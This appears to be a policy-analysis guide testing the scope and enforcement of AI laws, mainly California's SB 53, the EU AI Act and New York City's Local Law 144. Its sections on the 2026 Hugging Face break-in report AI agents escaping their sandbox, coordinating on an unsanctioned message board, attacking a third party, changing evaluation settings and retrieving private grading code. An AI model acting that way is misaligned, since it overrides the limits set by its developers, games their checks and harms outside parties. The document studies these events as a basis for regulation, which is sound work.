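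Two tests can reveal gaps between a stated principle and the rules that carry it out. The scope test checks the headline principle against the definitions in a single text, and the draft comparison tracks how those definitions changed between the drafts and the final version.

### The scope test

1. List the actors, systems and events that an ordinary reader would expect the headline to cover. Do this before reading the definitions.
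2. Choose concrete cases for each item, including some near the edge and any events that have really happened.
3. Take each case through the definitions. When a definition contains another defined term, look that up too, until only ordinary words remain.
4. Apply the exemptions, then check which duties and penalties attach to the cases that are left.
5. Record whether each case is in, out or arguable, and copy down the words that decided it.

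Two texts could serve as the headline statement of SB 53's purpose. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The legislature was more specific in its findings at the start of the act. It listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, and called timely incident reports essential for authorities to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A reader would therefore expect the law to cover the leading companies, their most advanced models, and hacking or loss of control at an early stage.

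AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 4 × 10^25 afterwards exceeds the threshold. A "frontier developer" has trained such a model or has started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

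Only large frontier developers have to write and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with a big enough model must therefore report incidents to the state, but the chapter that creates this duty sets no fine for failing to do so. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $3 billion during 2027 stays in the lighter tier until January 2028.

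The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from software combinations to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

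A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

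The table runs some invented cases through these definitions.

| Case | Result | Deciding words or number |
|---|---|---|
| A company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | All duties apply | Both thresholds |
| A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains the same model | Lighter duties, no civil penalty | "Large frontier developer" |
| A laboratory trains a biology model with 10^24 operations | Outside the act | 10^26 operations |
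| A spy copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report due | "Results in death or bodily injury" |
| A frontier model helps an amateur make a pathogen that kills 60 people | Report due | More than 50 people |
| The pathogen kills 20 people and injures nobody else | Probably no report due | More than 50 people |
| Hackers direct a frontier model through an attack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably no report due | "No meaningful human oversight" |

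The last case is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. The findings list AI-enabled hacking as a malicious use, which normally has a human behind it, but the clause on cyberattacks applies only if no human meaningfully oversees the model. The table includes "probably" because a lawyer could still argue that the clause applies if the model worked alone for days between instructions, and courts must interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes.

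Because the analyst chooses the cases, a hostile analyst can fill the table with cases that the rule excludes. The table also cannot show how often each kind of case arises. Real events are harder to cherry-pick if the analyst includes every known event in some category and period.

### Comparing successive drafts

A definition that looks narrow may have been written that way or narrowed later. To find out, the analyst collects each dated version of the text, compares the definitions, and marks each change as narrower, wider or unclear. The analyst then applies every version to the same cases, because deleting a single verb can change the outcome of several cases and a long rewrite may change none.

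SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill, is a useful predecessor to SB 53. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) contains its text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the July 2025 draft of SB 53. The committee's later analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes since July.

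| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, with full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm | Over 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
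| Cyberattacks | Model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions | Model conducts or assists | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, reportable on the same condition as theft | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
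| Deceiving the developer | No separate category | Reportable outside a test designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

Most of the changes between July and September narrowed the law. The spy who copies model weights without hurting anyone would have triggered a report under the July draft but does not under the enacted law. The same is true of the hackers, because the July draft listed the capacity to "assist in a cyberattack" and the enacted law drops "assist". The July draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the enacted law requires a single incident. A series of a hundred thefts of $20 million each would therefore no longer count as a catastrophe.

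Two changes went the other way. The casualty threshold for a catastrophe fell from over 100 to over 50. The second change, to the duties of smaller developers, was more complicated. In the text of 8 July, every developer above the computing threshold had the full set of duties. The committee then proposed to exempt those with less than $100 million in revenue. The final version raised that figure to $500 million but gave the exempted developers the lighter duties described above. An analyst who compared only the revenue thresholds would conclude that coverage had simply narrowed and miss the lighter duties.

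According to the September analysis, the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. They dropped the outside audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The texts prove the narrowing, and the committee's account supports the link to opponents' objections, but neither shows which company or trade group secured which wording.

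SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in its obligations as well as its definitions. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Penalties for violations that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations. SB 53 instead requires developers to disclose their own practices and follow them.

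In his veto message, Newsom argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. SB 53 met the second objection by loosening the duties, but did little about the first, since it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue threshold.

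Later versions also gave officials less power to correct the scope. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds by regulation, and the July draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology instead makes annual recommendations to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027, on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These recommendations do not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", the definitions that exclude most of the cases above.

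### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the matter.

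That phrase covers a staff member on the safety testing team. It probably does not cover a product engineer who finds evidence of an escape in a server log, and it does not cover an outside specialist hired to attack the company's models. SB 1047 would have protected corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. The July draft of SB 53 barred large developers from gagging the suppliers of their risk assessments or those suppliers' staff. Late amendments dropped contractors from the bill, so red-teamers and auditors have no protection under these clauses, as the September analysis points out.

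*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) calls SB 53's whistleblower protections an illusion. This criticism fits contractors better than employees. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for employees outside its own definition. Since SB 53 also makes it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, a product engineer who reports such a violation is protected. The engineer is not protected when reporting a real danger that breaks no rule, for instance one the framework didn't anticipate.

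The whistleblower clauses also contain their own definition of "critical safety incident", which is slightly wider than the one for reporting. It applies to all foundation models, including those below the computing threshold, and it counts theft of weights that leads only to property damage. This definition determines which employees are covered, so a covered employee may handle a kind of incident that the company has no duty to report. An analyst who stops at the first definition of the term will misread the whistleblower clauses.

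### The break-in at Hugging Face

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated copies of the models had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI itself disclosed the event. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and Constantin reports that none of the incidents triggered California's law.

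Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. He also reports that Wiener thinks Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 and signed the narrower SB 53, should have gone with the original draft.

OpenAI is well above the revenue threshold, and the test environment does not put its models outside the act. The act's definition of a frontier model does not require release, and the state's incident report form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The act may not cover a model partway through training, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and an unfinished model may not have reached that number.

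The break-in doesn't qualify mainly because it doesn't match any event on the act's list. It was plainly a loss of control, but the list requires death or bodily injury, and no one has reported either. If the agents reached any frontier model's weights, that would be excluded for the same reason. The break-in was also a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the act treats as one way a catastrophe can happen, but nothing in the reports suggests 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

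The remaining type of incident, deception of the developer, is the only one that requires no victim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's account of 19 July, when five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception seems not to apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills. But a regulator would have to decide whether breaking through a control counts as a "deceptive" technique, and whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that was added late. The state's position implies that at least one condition was not met, though a lawyer could reasonably argue otherwise.

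Under the July 2025 draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. The draft required a report when loss of control caused financial damage, and investigating and repairing a break-in costs a company money. Whether SB 1047 would have required a report is less clear than Wiener's comment suggests. It covered autonomous behaviour that no user requested and critical failures of technical controls, and the break-in seems to fit both. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed.

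From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without company names. Because of the exclusion, none of the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has to appear in it, so a low count would be weak evidence that agents rarely escape. The exclusion does not rule out all legal action, since California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

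In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, ties the request to the break-in. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models cannot get around internal controls.

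OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it includes near misses. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which embarrassed OpenAI, but not the agents that tampered with OpenAI's own computers, since those do not belong to a third party. It would also exclude an agent that shut down a hospital's systems without exposing any records, because the definition requires a loss of confidentiality. OpenAI's separate request on cybersecurity might deal with the internal cases, but as a matter of protection rather than incident monitoring.

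### The case for a narrow scope

The legislature and Anthropic have both defended narrow definitions. The legislature wrote in its findings that it aims to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged that smaller developers' models may need legislation later. Anthropic argued in its letter of support, which the September analysis reprints, that companies unlikely to develop powerful models should not face unnecessary burdens.

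Numerical thresholds also make a law predictable. Before training starts, a developer can estimate its computing use and look up its revenue, but it can't know whether a regulator will consider the finished model dangerous. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. Revenue meets both criteria fairly well. Computing use is harder for outsiders to check because they usually depend on what the developer discloses.

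Broad incident definitions also have drawbacks. The July draft made any unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights reportable, which on a literal reading includes an employee opening a file without permission. Officials who receive hundreds of such reports may miss an important one. A broad definition also has no effect if the governor vetoes the bill, as happened with SB 1047, while SB 53, which has a narrower definition, is in force.

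These arguments support limits on the expensive duties better than limits on reporting, because writing a safety framework costs a small company a lot and reporting a break-in costs it little. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California must ensure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. For a law meant to gather evidence, reports of near misses are more useful than reports of confirmed disasters, which the authorities would hear about anyway. The requirement of death or injury is the most damaging limit on reporting because it excludes near misses.

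The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations criticized the bill as too narrow. They argued that the law should be based on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of influential models. They quoted the governor's own expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Their letter also asked for fewer disclosures, longer deadlines and a 60-day right to correct violations, so they were not seeking broader regulation overall. But their point about DeepSeek is valid, and the lower tier addresses it only partly, because a capable model trained with less computing power is outside both tiers.

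The expert group pointed to the EU AI Act as a more flexible model. The Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It also lets regulators weigh other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users. A scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold.

### The EU's high-risk list and its exemption

The EU AI Act bases its rules for most other AI systems on how they are used. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. Providers of systems for those uses have the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use counted as high-risk.

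The final Act added an exemption in Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider can rely on this when the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
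- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that the list covers.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its task.

Hiring software shows how the exemption works. The list covers systems that filter or evaluate job applicants. A tool that converts CVs into a common format does a narrow procedural task, so its provider can probably claim the exemption. A tool that ranks applicants doesn't qualify. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a tool that writes a short summary of each CV for the recruiter. It could count as preparation, but the summary may influence who gets an interview, and if the tool evaluates applicants' abilities from personal data, it may amount to profiling.

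The provider decides that question first, and it has an interest in the answer. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to national authorities on request. An auditor can therefore count the registered exemptions and examine a sample of them. By contrast, a California developer that concludes an event is not a critical safety incident has no duty to tell anyone.

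Ruschemeier and Bareis, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, criticise what they call the Act's watered-down assessments. They trace the Act's weaknesses largely to its conflicting aims. It is meant to protect fundamental rights using methods from product safety law while also building a competitive European AI market. They add that large US technology companies lobbied aggressively in the final phase of the negotiations.

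An analyst can test a list like this on a large sample of real products. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 company AI systems under the draft Act. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, compared with the Commission's earlier estimate of 5% to 15%.

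The sample was not random, and because the study predates the final Article 6(3), its percentages apply to a version of the law that never took effect. Some of the 18% would now qualify for the exemption. The unresolved 40% is more useful for studying gaps, because it measures how often the definitions left a system's classification unclear. The exemption probably did not shrink that group much, since it added questions of judgement, such as whether a system "materially" influences a decision. Anyone repeating the exercise on the final text should report the unresolved share separately and have at least two people classify each system, to help distinguish unclear definitions from one reader's mistakes.

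## Checking whether a rule can be enforced and has been

A law that covers a system may still change nothing if nobody looks for breaches or can punish them. Enforcement therefore needs a separate check. The statute provides only part of the evidence, and the rest comes from case records, audits of the enforcing agency and occasional lawsuits.

### The enforcement checklist

The check has seven items. Each can be answered on paper, from the law itself, and again from what officials have done with it.

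| Item | On paper | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Named enforcer | The office that the law makes responsible | Whether that office has taken up the work |
| Investigative powers | The right to demand records, inspect or question staff | Demands sent, and what came back |
| Staff and budget | Posts and money that the legislature authorised | People who work on this law |
| Penalty size | The maximum, and how the law counts violations | Fines that offenders have paid |
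| Who may sue | Officials only, or also workers, customers and rivals | Suits filed, and by whom |
| Date of application | When duties bind, and when penalties start | Whether either date has moved |
| Cases brought | Any duty to publish enforcement records | Investigations, settlements and judgments |

An analyst can fill in most of the middle column in an afternoon. The right-hand column takes much longer, and it can't be inferred from the middle one because strong powers may rarely be used.

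The number of enforcement cases can't show on its own whether a law is working. That number is roughly the number of breaches, times the chance that officials detect a breach, times the chance that they act on it. If companies break a law 100 times, and officials notice 4% of the breaches and pursue half of those, there are two cases. There are also two cases if companies break a law four times, and officials notice every breach and pursue half. The first law is failing and the second is working well, so an analyst needs some estimate of the number of breaches that doesn't come from the enforcer.

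The size of a penalty also doesn't show, by itself, how well a rule deters violations. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that deterrence depends roughly on the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. A company that reasons this way would treat a $1 million fine with a 1% chance of detection as an average cost of $10,000.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-measured case, because two groups outside the enforcing agency have looked for breaches. The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or ranks job candidates or staff up for promotion. As N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. Penalties start at $500.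 *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithms. On paper, the law looks fairly enforceable, because it names an enforcer (the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection) and imposes duties whose results should be visible online.

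For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports at 18 employers and notices at 13.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. The duties bind only employers that use a covered tool, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool is covered if its score is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion that a person has reached. Each employer judges whether its own tool meets this test and doesn't have to tell anyone the answer. An employer with no audit on its website may therefore use no such tool, may use one that it considers out of scope, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't distinguish these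 cases, and Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". The share of employers without a required audit could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

A missing notice proves even less, because the rules let employers notify candidates by letter or e-mail instead of online. A New York employer that decides its tool is out of scope leaves no record of that decision, unlike a provider that claims the EU's high-risk exemption.

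The audits that did appear were probably not typical either. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so if 50% of men and 42% of women pass a screen, the ratio for women is 0.84. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to drop the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it.

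The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement of the same law and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies reviewed, the department had found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential instances that it had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff.

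If all 17 were real breaches, the department caught about 6% of them. That makes the expected penalty for a single $500 violation about $30. The law counts each day of unlawful use separately, so a full year would carry at least $182,500 in penalties if fully enforced, and about $11,000 on average at the same detection rate. Even that average is too high, since it assumes that the department looks at the employer in the first place. However, the auditors described the 17 only as potential breaches, and a sample of 32 is small.

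The department relied mainly on complaints, and the auditors found that it had received only two about these tools in two years. When they tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75% of their calls about the law never reached the department. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local news blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department also had trouble spotting breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, and applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Applicants who get no notice don't know they have anything to complain about, so failing to notify them, the worst breach of the law, is also the least likely to produce a complaint. The low number of complaints was therefore not a sign of good compliance.

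Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement among the findings. The department has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. Repeating the 32-company review would be a good way to check whether it has adopted them.

### SB 53: who checks, and with what

Under California's SB 53, developers send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Attorney General brings cases under the act. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law-firm blog, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. It adds that whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, but can win only court orders and their legal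 fees. Nobody else has a right to sue.

SB 53 is weakest in its investigative powers. It created no inspectors and, in its final form, requires no outside audits. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but under general powers much older than the act. The Office of Emergency Services mostly receives what companies choose to classify as reportable. Staff of a California Assembly committee described even the stricter July 2025 draft as "very light-touch".

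Singer, Ziosi and colleagues view the same design more favourably, as "trust but verify". They see company disclosure, backed by official checks, as a way out of what they call an evidence dilemma, in which a state may lock in bad rules by legislating early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. The idea came from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047.

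The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but while the trusting half took effect in January 2026, most of the verifying half has yet to be built. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Their judgement deserves attention partly because of who they are, which is also a reason for some caution. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of their advisory group now works at OpenAI.

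The fine is also small relative to revenue. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 17 hours' revenue for the smallest company covered. The leading developers are far larger. "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A company with half of that, $50 billion, takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

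The cap applies to each violation, though, and a company can commit many. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into the millions depending on how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. If a company ignored its framework for 100 days, a court would probably have to decide whether that counted as one violation or 100. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules might also cost it more in lost customers than the fine, but nobody has measured that.

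Outsiders can't judge whether SB 53 is being enforced by counting public cases, because the Attorney General's office may be investigating without saying so. After a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that an OpenAI release had broken the law, the office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### California v. OpenAI

California's largest action against a frontier developer so far began on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other occasions when the company lost control of its agents. The defendants are the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil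 Code's provision on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to rights that a whole community shares.

The caption of Bonta's suit doesn't mention SB 53. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes his lawyers as saying that their purpose is to "enforce California's consumer protection laws and to abate the public nuisance". News reports of the filing likewise list unfair competition and public nuisance as the claims. The suit as framed doesn't depend on SB 53, though the statute could still play a part, because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

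SB 53's absence is odd, because some of the allegations seem to fit it closely. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, gives the specific charge that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. The older laws may offer more, since they allow a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides for fines. Using them also avoids any argument about whether a break-in with no casualties meets SB 53's definitions.

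Much of the complaint compares OpenAI's public statements with its conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from those models, "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out, and learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta calls the result entirely foreseeable and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them.

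OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two counts may not use the same definition or cover the same months. Even so, an official with legal powers obtained a count about three times as high as the one OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, so published incident counts may understate the true number.

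Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The state says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" and provided a "smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) led with this charge of obstruction. The state went to court 47 days after serving the subpoena. Officials had the power to demand records and used it, but they say they still lack the records.

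OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He said that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. He also said that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. The claim of constructive engagement is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas, and his statement doesn't explain the difference between 27 and 80. His objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts and the state has sued neither over them.

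The size of the penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But much of the case is about misleading the public, and courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of many thousands of communications. An order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to OpenAI than either sum.

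Others have also relied on general law. Alabama opened an investigation in August 2026, before California announced its own, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) cites the state's consumer protection laws as the basis. Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes attempts by AI agents to get into targets including a university library and a government health database. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties, so the non-profits are in a weaker position than the state, but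 they couldn't have sued under SB 53 at all.

An analyst using the checklist should therefore search for cases by conduct, not by statute. A table of SB 53 prosecutions would miss everything described in the last few paragraphs. It would also be a mistake to credit SB 53 with the lawsuit, because the state might well have brought the same case without it.

Lansing draws a contrast with driverless cars. In November 2026, after a series of traffic violations, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways with immediate effect, and Waymo also pulled them from highways in its other markets. The department licenses those cars, so it could act before any dispute was resolved. No California office has that power over the testing of an AI model, so Bonta has to persuade a judge, and OpenAI can keep testing in the meantime.

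### When the date moves

A duty that doesn't apply yet has no breaches and no cases, so on most of the checklist it looks the same as a duty that everyone obeys. The checklist therefore needs a separate row for the date the duty takes effect, with the original date next to the current one.

| Rule | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | 1 January 2023 | Enforcement from 5 July 2023 |
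| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act | 1 February 2026 | 30 June 2026, then a replacement law due on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the fixed dates in May 2026. The Commission had a decent reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. But the people the high-risk rules were written to protect, such as job applicants and migrants, have to wait another 16 months.

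Some effects of the postponement are permanent. Under the Act as adopted, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt unless its provider later makes significant changes to its design. Each month of postponement therefore adds more systems to the exempt group. A hiring tool that goes on sale in mid-2027 and never changes much might never have to meet the duties.

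The row on general-purpose models shows a less obvious gap. Developers of those models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for a breach until a year later. Anyone who recorded only the first date would have counted the duties as enforceable a year too early.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, which placed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of high-risk systems. Legislators postponed it by five months in 2025. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI asked a court to block it on constitutional grounds, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*, an article about the company's earlier suit against a California law on the disclosure of training data. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one, mainly about telling people when software has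 affected a decision and why. A table of dates would show an 11-month delay, but the duty of reasonable care never took effect and won't in January. The text of a postponed rule needs to be reread each time the date changes, because companies that want more time usually want different wording too.

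## Tracking whether governments carry out their own promises

Laws also give tasks to governments, and ministries are not fined for missing deadlines. The enforcement checklist is of little use for these tasks because the government would usually have to punish itself. Outsiders can still check whether officials did the work.

To track promises line by line, an analyst splits an order or declaration into separate tasks and gives each one a row in a table. The row records the exact words, who must act, what they must deliver, the deadline, and the document or event that would prove delivery. The analyst then searches for that proof and enters a status, a link and the date of the search.

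### Three laws and 45 tasks

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) tracks whether the US government carried out three measures that have the force of law: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI inside government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers listed every instruction with wording like "shall publish" or "shall consider", then searched in October and November 2022 for proof that each had been carried out. Three rows from the 2019 order show how much the tasks vary.

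| Task | Who must act | Deadline | Proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
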